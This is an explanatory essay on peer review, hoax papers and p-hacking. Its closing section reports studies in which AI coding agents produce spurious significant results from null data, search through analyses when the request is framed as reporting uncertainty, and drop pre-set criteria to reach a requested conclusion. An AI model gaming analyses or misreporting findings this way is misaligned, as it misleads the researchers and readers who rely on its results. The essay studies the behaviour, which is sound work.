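Irrelevant equations and neuroscience don't seem to impress people who know enough mathematics or neuroscience to see that they are irrelevant. This protection probably doesn't extend far beyond the expert's own field. A paper that combines several fields can impress each reviewer with the parts that reviewer understands least, and some hoaxers have relied on this.

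The preference for positive results persists among senior academics. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) asked 480 economists to judge descriptions of hypothetical studies, and varied whether each study found a sizeable effect or a null result, meaning an estimate too close to zero to be statistically significant. In one description, $8,000 of financial aid raised the share of students completing a degree by either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points. Both versions had the same sample and the same standard error, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be by chance. The economists thought studies with null results were 14 percentage points less likely to be published, and rated their quality about a third of a standard deviation lower. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students.

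Experience made no difference to the influence of reputation either. In Huber and colleagues' study, the author's name swayed the recommendations of more frequently cited reviewers as much as those of other reviewers. Reviewers may need some expertise to be influenced by a famous name, since most people outside economics have never heard of Vernon Smith. More-cited researchers were especially likely to accept an invitation that carried Smith's name, perhaps because they were more likely to recognise it.

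Agreement with a reviewer's theory is the influence that depends most directly on expertise, because someone who has never heard of the dispute about rewards has no side in it. Mahoney's reviewers had published or reviewed in a field that took one side, and the knowledge that qualified them to review the paper also gave them a stake in its result.

This division between cues that fade with expertise and cues that persist is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. Mahoney had no comparison group of laypeople or reviewers from the opposing camp, so he couldn't show that the same results would have pleased one side and annoyed the other. Chopra and colleagues compared junior economists with senior ones, a much narrower range of expertise than Weisberg's novices and neuroscientists, and only 3.4% of the economists they invited took part. People rated a short paragraph in the neuroscience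 experiments and a full manuscript in Huber's and Emerson's, so the task may explain some of the differences between cues. There is also some evidence against the division. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a classic experiment on judging decisions by their outcomes, mentions research suggesting that seniority weakens that bias. A better study would put several cues into the same manuscripts and send them to laypeople, researchers from other fields and specialists on both sides of a dispute.

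If the division does hold, hiring better experts to grade AI answers would solve only part of the problem. A neuroscientist should recognise padding about the frontal lobe, but might grade an answer that repeats their favourite theory more leniently than someone with no opinion on it would.

### When it is reasonable to use a cue

Reviewers who rely on reputation are not necessarily making a mistake. Ahuja (2022), in *The system of peer review tends to favour established names and institutions*, notes the argument that status is a sensible short cut, since prizes are one benchmark of quality. Statistics gives this argument some support. Suppose that a reviewer knows the average quality of an author's papers, and that both the author's papers and the reviewer's errors follow normal distributions. The best estimate of a new paper's quality is then

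*w* × (the author's average) + (1 − *w*) × (the reviewer's own reading), where *w* = σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²).

Here σ_q² is how much the author's papers vary in quality, and σ_e² is how much the reviewer's estimates of quality vary around the truth. If the two are equal, the reviewer should give reputation half the weight. A reviewer who can check very little should give it more, so reputation matters most for the claims that review is worst at testing.

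The formula doesn't justify everything Huber and colleagues observed. An editor usually knows who wrote a paper and wants to learn something new from the reviewer. If the reviewer's verdict already reflects the author's reputation and the editor also allows for it, that reputation counts twice. Nobody knows how good Smith and Inoua's paper was, so we can't tell whether the reviewers who saw Smith's name were too generous or the others too harsh.

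Expected results can be good evidence too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the effects a field expects are real, and that a study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. A study that finds the expected effect would be wrong about 1.5% of the time, while a study that finds nothing would be wrong about 46% of the time. A busy reviewer would be right to spend more effort on the study that finds nothing. That could explain what Emerson's reviewers did, but it can't justify giving a lower score to an identical methods section.

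The penalty for null results that Chopra and colleagues found is harder to defend in this way. If economists penalised null results because they were unexpected, the penalty should have shrunk when the description said that experts had predicted a null result. It didn't, though it grew when experts had predicted a large effect. In a further experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers rated null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise than significant ones with the same standard errors, which looks like a mistake in statistical reasoning.

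Even a reasonable shortcut depends on authors not exploiting it. A reputation like Smith's is hard to fake because it takes decades to build, but anyone willing to choose an analysis to fit or invent the data can easily produce an expected result. The 1.5% error rate in the example holds only if every author ran the study and reported the actual result. If an author makes up the expected effect, the conclusion will still be right 80% of the time, because the field's expectations are good, but the paper provides no evidence for it. Later studies may even confirm the result, leaving little reason to go back and check the paper.

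## Hoax papers and what their acceptance shows

Since the 1990s, several people have written papers they knew to be worthless, sent them to journals or conferences, and announced which ones were accepted. These hoaxes resemble the BMJ's experiments with planted errors, but hoaxers rarely include a comparison group and often start with a low opinion of the people they are testing.

A journal can accept a hoax because nobody qualified reviewed it, because reviewers missed the flaw, or because an editor overrode reviewers who had pointed the flaw out. Only the cases where reviewers missed the flaw are evidence of experts' blind spots, and these are less common among the famous hoaxes than their reputation suggests.

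### Papers that no reviewer read

In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an essay by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, on the supposed philosophical and political meaning of quantum gravity. Sokal then announced that it was a parody. One passage connected the axiom of choice with the "pro-choice" position on abortion. The axiom, a principle of set theory, says that for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, some set contains exactly one member of each. In a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel called such errors elementary and said the essay overflowed with them.

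*Social Text* did not use outside reviewers, and its editors did not ask another physicist whether Sokal's essay made sense. Andrew Ross, one of the editors, called it a "non-refereed journal" in a message that Windward (1996) forwarded to an academic mailing list. By Ross's account, the editors found the essay "a little hokey" and would have rejected it if a humanist or social scientist had written it. They asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes, but he resisted, and they put the essay aside. Some months later they printed it unchanged in a special issue on disputes between scientists and their critics, as an example of how a physicist approaches philosophy.

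The editors thus disliked Sokal's essay and published it largely because of who he was, much as Vernon Smith's name helped a finance paper. Sokal first concluded that parts of the academic left had become intellectually lazy. A year later he wrote that "not much can be deduced" from the publication (quoted in al-Gharbi 2018). He thought it proved only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty by printing an article on physics they couldn't understand and not consulting anyone who could.

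Stanley Fish, a literary theorist, objected that scholars have to take one another's reports on trust, so deceiving them proves little. Boghossian and Nagel agreed that a referee must trust an experimenter's account of the methods and results, which is generally impossible to verify, but replied that a philosophical argument doesn't require such trust because all of it is on the page. Their reply is also useful for judging the later hoaxes.

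SCIgen, a program written by three MIT graduate students in 2005, produces grammatical but meaningless computer science papers. It uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing placeholders with phrases that may themselves contain placeholders, until only words remain. One rule might produce a sentence claiming that some device can be made some adjective, and other rules would fill in the device and the adjective. The students' page, MIT's *SCIgen*, recommends the program for testing conferences suspected of very low standards. The students sent two papers to one such conference. It rejected one and accepted the other "as a non-reviewed paper", according to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*, then withdrew the invitation once the story was out.

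Other people began using SCIgen in earnest. By 2012 the computer scientist Cyril Labbé had found its output in the proceedings of more than 30 conferences, according to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature* (Labbé, Labbé and Portet) reports that IEEE and Springer later withdrew more than 120 SCIgen papers. A wider search, described in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (Cabanac and Labbé, 2021), found 243 from 19 publishers. The publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34, but were still offering the other 197 without warning, sometimes for a fee. Some of the papers had bibliographies edited to include genuine references, which let fraudsters raise the citation counts of real papers whether or not anyone read the text.

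Anyone who knew computer science could tell from one page that a SCIgen paper wasn't research, so almost certainly nobody qualified had read the accepted ones. Cabanac and Labbé estimate that SCIgen produced 75 of every million papers in computing. We can't tell from this how easily such papers are accepted, because nobody knows how many SCIgen papers conferences have rejected.

In AI training, the equivalent would be a grader who enters scores without reading the answers. A developer can catch such graders by mixing in answers whose quality is already known, but removing these graders doesn't show what the careful ones miss.

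### Bohannon's 304 submissions

In *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in Science, the journalist John Bohannon describes a hoax he ran in 2013 that was large enough to distinguish the three kinds of failure. He used a program to generate 304 versions of a paper claiming that a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells, and sent one version to each of 304 open-access publishers that charge authors a publication fee.

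The errors were easy to see. According to the caption of the first graph, the effect depended on the dose, but the graph showed the same modest effect at every dose across a 100,000-fold range. The treated cells received the molecule in a solution containing a lot of ethanol, which is toxic to cells, while the control cells received no ethanol. A second experiment was supposed to show that the molecule made cells more sensitive to radiation, but the control cells received no radiation.

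Two groups of Harvard biologists read drafts and helped Bohannon make the errors obvious and boring. The data in early drafts were strange enough to look like a possible breakthrough, so he toned them down.

When Bohannon's article went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The other 49 were still considering it or seemed to be defunct. He found signs of review behind 106 of the 255 decisions, and 70% of those journals accepted the paper. Only 36 submissions drew comments on any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. The table combines these figures based on the assumption that all 36 had reached a decision, so some counts may be slightly off.

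| What happened before the decision | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of review | 83 | 66 |
| Review that mentioned no scientific problem | 58 | 12 |
| Review that mentioned a scientific problem | 16 | 20 |

Slightly more than half of the acceptances had no review, and in about a tenth, editors overrode the review. Review may have failed in the remaining 58, but many of these probably weren't failures by experts, because most of the reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language, which someone with no scientific training could have checked.

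In the BMJ's eight-error experiment, 84% of reviewers found at least one of the planted weaknesses. In Bohannon's hoax, only about a third of the journals that reviewed the paper sent back a comment on even one scientific problem, although its errors seem more blatant. The comparison is rough because the papers were different, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of the hoax's reviewers were unqualified or barely read the paper. A specific tendency to overlook missing control groups is a much less likely explanation.

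Better reviewers would not have changed the outcome in the 16 cases where a journal accepted the paper against its reviewers' judgement. If a journal raised a serious scientific problem but left room for revision, Bohannon sent back a version with more photographs of lichens, fancier formatting and extra detail about the methods, but did not fix the fatal errors. The journals had a financial reason to accept these revisions, since they earned a fee only if they published. One journal sent an invoice for $3,100 with its acceptance. If acceptance is the reward, as it is for an author, the expert's judgement had no effect on the reward in these 16 cases.

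Some editors defended themselves much as Fish had defended *Social Text*. The editor of the *European Journal of Chemistry*, which accepted the paper, called the affair a breakdown in trust and denied that peer review had failed. But a reader who trusted every measurement could still see that the graph contradicted its caption.

Bohannon's choice of journals is more open to criticism. He took his targets from a directory of supposedly credible open-access journals and from a blacklist of publishers that the librarian Jeffrey Beall considered predatory. Among publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the directory. Bohannon didn't try any subscription journals, so we can't tell from his hoax whether they would have done better. *PLOS ONE*, an open-access journal that some people had criticised for poor quality control,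 asked about the treatment of the animals that supplied the cells and then rejected the paper on scientific grounds.

### The Grievance Studies papers

Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian (not the Boghossian who defended Sokal) wanted to show that journals in gender studies and related fields would publish absurd work if its politics were right. In 2017 Lindsay and Boghossian had published a spoof, "The Conceptual Penis as a Social Construct", in a journal that charged authors a fee. They later conceded that the journal accepted it mainly because of lax standards. For the next project, the three targeted ranked, peer-reviewed journals and refused to pay for publication.

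The hoaxers' own account, *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018), lists 20 papers. When the project ended, journals had accepted seven, the hoaxers had given up on six after rejections, and the other seven were unresolved. The project ended early because people on social media ridiculed a published paper about "rape culture" among dogs in parks, and reporters could find no credible trace of its author or her institute.

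The early papers were cruder, and none reached reviewers. The hoaxers admitted that they had been wrong to expect a respected gender studies journal to publish an obvious spoof. They then studied the literature and followed reviewers' advice. After a few months, 94% of their papers were going out for review.

In a fuller reanalysis published in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, the sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz (2020) counted 37 reviews, averaging 1,037 words. They contained 97 suggestions of literature the hoaxers could use. One reviewer remarked that the authors had been unusually conscientious in taking comments into account. Lagerspetz concludes that the hoaxers ended up testing whether they could learn, with reviewers' help, to write a credible paper in a neighbouring field.

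The hoaxers adapted their papers to reviewers' comments, which the BMJ's experiments could not show. One of the unresolved papers reported that four men had watched 2,328 hours of pornography in a year and taken a psychological test before and after each session. A reviewer advised removing the statistics because statistics on four people are close to meaningless. In the next draft, the hoaxers largely stopped trying to explain away unclear statistics, but they still relied on sessions that had never taken place. The journal then asked for a further revision. The reviewer's criticism was correct, and it helped the hoaxers reduce the visible problem with the statistics while still using invented data that readers could not detect.

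### Invented data and open argument

Journals accepted papers with invented data more often than the rest. Judging by the hoaxers' descriptions, five of the 20 papers reported studies that nobody had carried out, and journals accepted three of them. Those three were the dog park paper, a paper on male customers at a restaurant chain with scantily dressed waitresses, and one on men's use of sex toys. Journals accepted four of the other 15, which consisted of argument, personal reflection or, in one case, mostly poetry.

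Al-Gharbi makes the same comparison, and Lagerspetz also concludes that papers with supposed empirical results were the easiest to publish. But the numbers are small. If the seven acceptances had been spread at random among the 20 papers, the five with data would have received at least three of them about a fifth of the time.

Lagerspetz attributes the acceptance of hoax papers to reviewers having no real way to recognise invented results. The dog park paper described nearly 1,000 hours of observation, and one reviewer praised the fieldwork as a major part of its contribution. The hoaxers report that reviewers questioned the claim of one "dog rape" an hour, but apparently not the claim that the researcher had inspected the genitals of almost 10,000 dogs while asking the owners about their own sexuality. When reviewers asked for more detail about the data collection, the hoaxers expanded their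 description of the invented fieldwork.

By Boghossian and Nagel's standard, accepting invented observations shows a limit of peer review in any field that relies on observations, but little about gender studies in particular. The hoaxers' defenders can reply that some of the papers' reasoning was also bad. A commenter under *Hoaxes in general* (2018), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argued that the dog park paper's conclusions would not have followed even from real data, and that reviewers should have noticed.

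Papers without data ought to be a better test, since reviewers could read the whole argument. The poetry paper doesn't count, because Lagerspetz found that the journal accepted it without peer review. Three others passed review: a proposal for a non-competitive form of bodybuilding for fat people, an argument that hoaxes against social justice scholarship are unethical, and an essay on solidarity among feminists adapted from part of a chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*.

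But it is hard to say whether the reviewers of these papers made a mistake. Many academics sincerely believe that such hoaxes are unethical, and a journal may publish a debatable opinion. The hoaxers continued to defend their methods, but they agreed in *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated* (2021) that the journal should reinstate their retracted bodybuilding paper, which makes it difficult to call its acceptance a mistake.

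*A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (2023) finds that several of the papers were milder than the hoaxers later claimed. Pluckrose wrote that one of them recommended chaining white students to the classroom floor. The manuscript suggested inviting students to sit on the floor or wear light chains, and stressed that this was voluntary. The hoaxers said the dog park paper recommended training men like dogs, but it called the training "purely metaphorical". Al-Gharbi makes a similar point about the *Mein Kampf* paper, citing a historian of Nazism who found that the hoaxers had avoided Hitler's more provocative ideas and altered the passage beyond recognition. Reviewers can't have overlooked the outrageous proposals the hoaxers described, because the manuscripts didn't contain them.

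Three of the six papers accepted after review used invented data, which the reviewers had no way to detect, and people still disagree about whether the other three were seriously flawed.

### The missing comparisons

The hoaxers' own record counts against their conclusion that "just about anything can be made to work" in these fields if it fits the prevailing morality and shows knowledge of the literature. Lindsay later said they had made 48 submissions to 29 journals. Al-Gharbi calculates that journals turned down 77% of these, even if requests for revision count as successes. Lagerspetz, working from the correspondence the hoaxers published, counts 28 submissions and 21 final decisions, a third of them acceptances. He notes that Lindsay's higher figure seems to include early attempts missing from the project's website.

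Lagerspetz also found that journals that accepted a paper had an average impact factor of 0.89, compared with 1.58 for journals that rejected one. Impact factor measures how often researchers cite a journal's articles. The higher-impact journals may have had better reviewers. But the order of submission could also produce this pattern, because authors often try a stronger journal first and a weaker one after a rejection, and by then the hoax authors had revised their papers using the earlier reviewers' comments.

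A control group would have helped settle what the acceptances meant. To show that politics made the difference, the hoaxers could have sent the same journals equally weak papers with the opposite conclusion, much as Mahoney swapped the results of his invented experiment. To show that gender studies journals were unusually gullible, they could have sent comparable invented data to journals in economics or medicine. To show that reviewers couldn't tell good work from bad, they could have submitted sincere papers with real data alongside the hoaxes. Al-Gharbi expects the sincere papers would have done better.

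The closest thing to a control is a count by the sociologist Gabriel Rossman, which al-Gharbi quotes. Gender and cultural studies journals accepted the hoaxers' papers or asked for revisions in 11 of 15 cases, while sociology journals rejected all six they received. Rossman took this as evidence of a problem particular to fields whose names end in "studies". But al-Gharbi points out that the hoaxers knew gender studies better than sociology. Sociology journals also tend to expect quantitative work, so the hoaxers' sociology papers may have been worse imitations.

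Most of the public argument about the hoaxes was over how often respected journals publish papers their authors consider absurd, and whether other fields do better. A single hoax can't answer either question, though it is enough to show, without a control group, that a respected journal can publish such a paper.

Sokal's essay and the SCIgen papers are of little use for predicting how experts will judge AI answers, because no expert reviewed Sokal's essay and probably none read the SCIgen papers. Bohannon's hoax is mainly evidence that some journals accept papers without reviewing them, although it also shows that an editor can disregard an accurate review. Grievance Studies is the only one of the four hoaxes in which specialists clearly engaged with the papers at length. Its acceptances are weak evidence that those specialists couldn't recognise a bad argument. The hoax is good evidence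 of how quickly authors can learn from reviewers, because within ten months three outsiders went from writing papers that editors wouldn't send out for review to having seven accepted.

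## P-hacking: results selected before the reviewer sees them

Unlike the Grievance Studies hoaxers, who had to invent their observations, a researcher with real data can reach a false result by trying several analyses and reporting only those that reach statistical significance. This practice, called p-hacking, doesn't require bad intentions, and every sentence in the finished paper can be true.

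### What a significance test guarantees

Suppose free school breakfasts have no effect on test scores. If a researcher compares pupils who got breakfast with pupils who didn't, the two averages will still differ a little, because no two groups of children are identical. A significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if breakfast did nothing, an assumption statisticians call the null hypothesis.

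The researcher divides the estimated effect by its standard error to get *z*. If the estimate is 4 points and the standard error is 2, then *z* is 2. Under the null hypothesis, a *z* at least that far from zero in either direction would occur about 4.6% of the time, and this percentage is the p-value. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5% (*z* beyond 1.96 in either direction). Economists also mark results that pass a looser threshold of 10% (*z* beyond 1.65) or a stricter one of 1% (*z* beyond 2.58).

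The test guarantees only that a researcher who tests effects that don't exist will get a significant result about one time in 20. The p-value is not the probability that breakfast has no effect, and even the one-in-20 rate doesn't hold if the researcher chose the test after seeing the data.

### How false positives add up

If a researcher runs *k* independent tests of effects that don't exist, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*k*.

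| Number of independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

A researcher can easily reach 20 analyses, since two outcomes, two ways of treating extreme values, two sets of control variables and three age groups make 24. Analyses of the same data tend to agree with one another, so the real chance of a false positive is lower than the formula gives. If all 24 always agreed, it would stay at 5%.

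Anyone who knows *k* can correct for it. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. A researcher with ten tests then counts a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.5%, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive just under 5%. A reviewer who sees one test can't apply the correction, because the paper doesn't report how many others the authors ran.

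Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated thousands of experiments in which the treatment had no effect, and measured how much a few ordinary research choices raised the rate of false positives above 5%. Choosing between two related outcomes, or averaging them, raised it to 9.5%. Adding ten people to each group of 20 when the first result wasn't significant raised it to 7.7%. Deciding afterwards whether to take account of participants' gender raised it to 11.7%, and deciding whether to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%. Combining all four raised it to 61%.

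"False-Positive Psychology" also produced a false result with real people. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had listened to another song, a statistically significant difference. A song can't change anyone's age, but the short write-up accurately described the students, the two songs, the adjustment and the p-value. It left out a third song, many other things the researchers had measured, and their repeated checks of the result while collecting data.

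A reviewer could read that write-up carefully and find no false statement in it. Readers would still draw the wrong conclusion from the p-value, because it would have its usual meaning only if the researchers had planned this one analysis.

Researchers can make the same error while running only one formal test. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an analyst studying a rise in the minimum wage who could look at either teenagers or adults. If the analyst glances at the data, sees a larger change in employment among teenagers and then tests only teenagers, the p-value is too low, even though the analyst did the test correctly and described it honestly. With two independent groups of equal size and no real effect in either, the chance of a false positive is almost 10%. The analyst may sincerely believe that teenagers were always the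 obvious group to study.

### Who removes the null results?

Published research contains few null results. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data from about 100,000 articles in political science journals. Fewer than 2% of the articles that relied on statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts.

Published papers alone can't show why null results are missing. Reviewers might reject them (filtering), or authors might learn not to submit them (adaptation). In 2014, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits found some evidence of adaptation when they followed 221 proposals that had won a competition to run survey experiments. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Many of the null results were never written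 up, so reviewers had no chance to reject them.

*Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) examines both explanations using manuscripts from every stage of review at the *Journal of Human Resources*, a selective economics journal. Between 2013 and 2018, the journal's editors rejected 2,365 submissions without review and 1,018 after review, and accepted 223. The researchers sampled the rejected papers, took all the accepted ones, and kept those that used one of four standard methods for estimating cause and effect. That left 705 manuscripts of 543 papers, because 162 accepted papers had both a first and a final draft in the set. The researchers collected 20,206 test statistics from the manuscripts' main tables.

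### What arrives at the journal

In the first drafts, 42% of the results were significant at the 5% level. The *z*-values had two peaks, one below 1 and the other around the 5% threshold, much like those in 25 leading economics journals.

The second hump is suspicious because, in any mixture of real and nonexistent effects, p-values just below 5% should be no more common than slightly smaller ones. Every p-value is equally likely when an effect doesn't exist, and small p-values are more likely than large ones when it does. Brodeur and colleagues split the range from 4% to 5% in half and found too many p-values in the upper half, next to the threshold. They found the same pattern just below 10%, but not just below 1%.

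Rounding explains some of this. If a paper prints an estimate of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010, *z* is exactly 2, although the unrounded numbers could give anything from 1.86 to 2.16. A *z* of 2 means a p-value of 4.55%, which falls in the suspicious half of the range. When the researchers allowed for rounding, nearly all their formal tests of this type no longer showed evidence of p-hacking, although the overall shape of the distribution hardly changed. The hump is real, but the share of it due to p-hacking is less certain than the paper's headline results suggest.

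The bunching also varied by method. Difference-in-differences compares how two groups change over time when a policy affects only one of them. Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the income limit for a benefit. Among results near the 5% threshold, those from difference-in-differences were about 16 percentage points more likely to be significant, possibly because the method leaves more room to choose a convenient comparison group or period. Authors' seniority, gender and record of publishing in top journals made no clear difference.

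### What editors and reviewers do with it

To compare the stages of review, Brodeur and colleagues calculated what share of the results close to a threshold fell on the significant side. For the 5% threshold, they used results with *z* between 1.66 and 2.26. A *z* of 1.9 is almost as strong evidence as a *z* of 2.0, so if results land just past the threshold much more often in one group of papers than in another, that suggests someone is selecting results.

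The table gives the differences in percentage points, adjusted for the editor, the method, and characteristics of the paper and its authors. Standard errors are in brackets. A positive number means the first group had more results on the significant side.

| Comparison | 10% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected without review, compared with sent to reviewers | 11.9 (4.8) | 2.2 (4.7) |
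| Reviewer weakly positive, compared with recommending rejection | 3.9 (2.8) | 5.3 (3.1) |
| Reviewer strongly positive, compared with recommending rejection | 4.6 (4.3) | 8.3 (5.0) |
| First draft of accepted papers, compared with final draft | 1.0 (3.8) | 2.7 (3.9) |
| Accepted papers, compared with all rejected papers | −1.3 (4.0) | 0.0 (3.9) |

Editors screened out papers whose results only just passed the 10% threshold. They may have recognised such results as flimsy, or the papers may have been weak in other ways that the researchers couldn't measure. When the researchers looked only at results closer to the threshold, the difference fell to about 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. Editors showed no similar aversion to results just past the 5% threshold.

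Reviewers, by contrast, tended to give more favourable recommendations to papers whose results fell just past the 5% significance threshold. This finding is only marginally significant, since the two estimates are 1.71 and 1.66 times their standard errors, barely past the 10% threshold. But it agrees with the experiment by Chopra and colleagues, in which economists rated the same hypothetical study lower when it had a null result.

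Revision changed the main results little, but the researchers collected only those. Authors usually answer reviewers' objections with extra checks elsewhere in the paper, so the main tables would have looked much the same even if those checks were useful.

Over the whole review process, accepted and rejected papers had almost the same share of results just past each threshold. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that review neither worsened nor reduced p-hacking, and that authors are mainly responsible for it. With a standard error of about 4 percentage points, the real difference could be up to about 8 points in either direction, as large as the apparent preference among reviewers. The estimates suggest that review had little effect, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

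### What the journal's records cannot settle

These comparisons are descriptive, because significant results were not randomly assigned to papers. A reviewer who praised a paper with significant results may have liked something else about it.

Economists often try a higher-ranked journal first, so authors had probably already changed the analyses in some of these first drafts to satisfy another journal's reviewers. Brodeur and colleagues reply that if those journals preferred significant results, they should have accepted the papers that had them, leaving fewer for the *Journal of Human Resources*. That reasonably answers the idea that earlier journals only filtered papers, but their reviewers may also have taught authors which results to present.

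About 59% of the rejected papers in the sample later appeared in another journal, and papers that editors rejected immediately were published elsewhere nearly as often as those rejected after review. Among submitted papers, there is little sign that journals in general kept null results from being published. If they had, the papers that never appeared anywhere should have had fewer significant results. Those papers did have somewhat fewer results just past the 10% significance threshold, but near the 5% threshold their results were 10 percentage points more likely to be significant than those of papers published elsewhere.

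De Gendre and Salamanca (2025), in *Reproduction Report on "Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias"*, reran the analysis and mostly obtained the same numbers. The main results held when small amounts of data were randomly removed, but they were sensitive to removing papers that contributed many estimates and to some equally reasonable versions of the tests. They also added formal tests, which supported the findings that editors' immediate rejections showed more bunching and that first and final drafts looked alike. They do not list reviewers' preference for significant results among the claims their tests support, and it was already the weakest finding in the original paper. They broadly agree with Brodeur and colleagues that the review process after editors' initial screening doesn't seem to affect p-hacking. Brodeur and colleagues published a response in 2026.

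### What authors say they do

Journal records begin at submission, so Brodeur and colleagues also surveyed economists who had published in 25 leading journals. They invited 561 economists, and 143 completed the survey, which covered the previous five years.

| Behaviour, at least once | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped a study after finding null results | 30% |
| Did not submit a paper after finding null results | 27% |
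| Reported only some of the outcomes they had examined | 46% |
| Reported only some of the analyses or experiments | 45% |
| Changed the hypothesis to fit the results better | 24% |
| Chose control variables after seeing the results | 24% |
| Excluded or reclassified data after seeing the effect of doing so | 17% |
| Expanded the sample or ran more experiments after analysing the data | 26% |

Some of these habits can be innocent. A paper that reported every analysis would be unreadable, and an author may leave one out because it had a bug. But people tend to under-report behaviour they are ashamed of, and three quarters of those invited did not complete the survey.

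On a scale from 1 to 10, survey respondents gave an average rating of 8 for how much statistical significance matters to editors and reviewers. Each additional point was associated with an 8-percentage-point increase in the chance that the respondent had abandoned or withheld a study with null results. This pattern is consistent with researchers adapting to what they think editors and reviewers want, although the survey can't establish that the belief caused the behaviour.

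Brodeur and colleagues think that economists overestimate how much statistical significance matters to reviewers. If so, authors are adapting to an exaggerated idea of what reviewers want. But the similarity between accepted and rejected papers is poor evidence that reviewers' preferences don't matter. If every author removed null results before submitting, those results would be equally rare in both groups, even if reviewers disliked them intensely.

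### Do AI agents p-hack?

AI coding agents, which write and run their own code, now do a lot of statistical work. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from early 2026 in which 39% of economists used them regularly. An agent can try dozens of analyses in one session and then choose which to report, so a result may be selected from many more analyses than a human author would run.

Gunsilius and colleagues gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero. When asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four was 98%. A single test planned in advance would have given a significant result 5% of the time. If the tests were independent, a researcher would have to pick the best of about 15 to reach 54%, and the best of about 76 to reach 98%.

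The request encourages this, because few people would call a null result a compelling finding and the agents could choose both the question and the method. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't restore the 5% rate because they had also decided which tests to count after seeing the data.

Agents are better at resisting p-hacking when someone asks them directly for a significant result. Asher and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents analyse four published political science datasets with null or nearly null results, under increasing pressure to find something. According to Balani and Panda's summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when the request described the search as a way to report uncertainty, they searched systematically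 through different analyses and produced inflated results. The inflation was greater for research designs that left more choices open, which fits the variation between methods that Brodeur and colleagues found among human economists. The agents had evidently learned to recognise the usual wording of a request to p-hack, but were much less reliable at recognising p-hacking itself.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each with a neutral request. They then repeated the runs, but told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support.

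| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to find support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to find support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs concluding that the data support it | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The estimates barely changed, and the small differences could easily be due to chance, but Claude Code's conclusions reversed. In the neutral condition, half of its conclusions quoted a rule it had set in advance for what would count as support, such as requiring at least four of six outcomes to be significant. Only two of 20 conclusions quoted such a rule when it was instructed to find support. It rarely loosened a rule openly and more often set none. In at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule, it concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

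Alizadeh and colleagues see this as bias in interpretation rather than estimation. The distinction is useful, but stable estimates don't rule out p-hacking. With a neutral request, Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, of which roughly ten significantly favoured the hypothesis, so it already had plenty of supportive results to choose from without changing the rest. A reviewer who received only the conclusion and a few chosen estimates couldn't see that most of the 53 showed no clear effect in either direction.

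Also, the prompt explicitly told the agents to select results, so Claude Code was following instructions in its reversal, not acting on its own initiative. A gentler prompt, which described the analyst as believing that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, raised the number of supportive conclusions only from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. In the human teams, by contrast, researchers who favoured tougher immigration policy got slightly more negative estimates than neutral researchers, but were no more likely to conclude that the data supported the hypothesis.

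Balani and Panda gave a model a fixed summary of results to interpret, with no ability to run analyses. They collected 480 responses under four kinds of instruction and had another model judge them. When told to build the strongest positive case it could, the model never mistook a clear null result for a real effect and never overlooked a confounder (another factor that explained the apparent effect). It misjudged the results of a study too small to settle the question in all 30 responses, but mostly by declaring too confidently that there was no effect. When told to be brutally critical, it cast unwarranted doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses. Pressure from instructions can therefore distort a conclusion in either direction, but this model did not produce the usual false positive when it had no other analyses to choose from.

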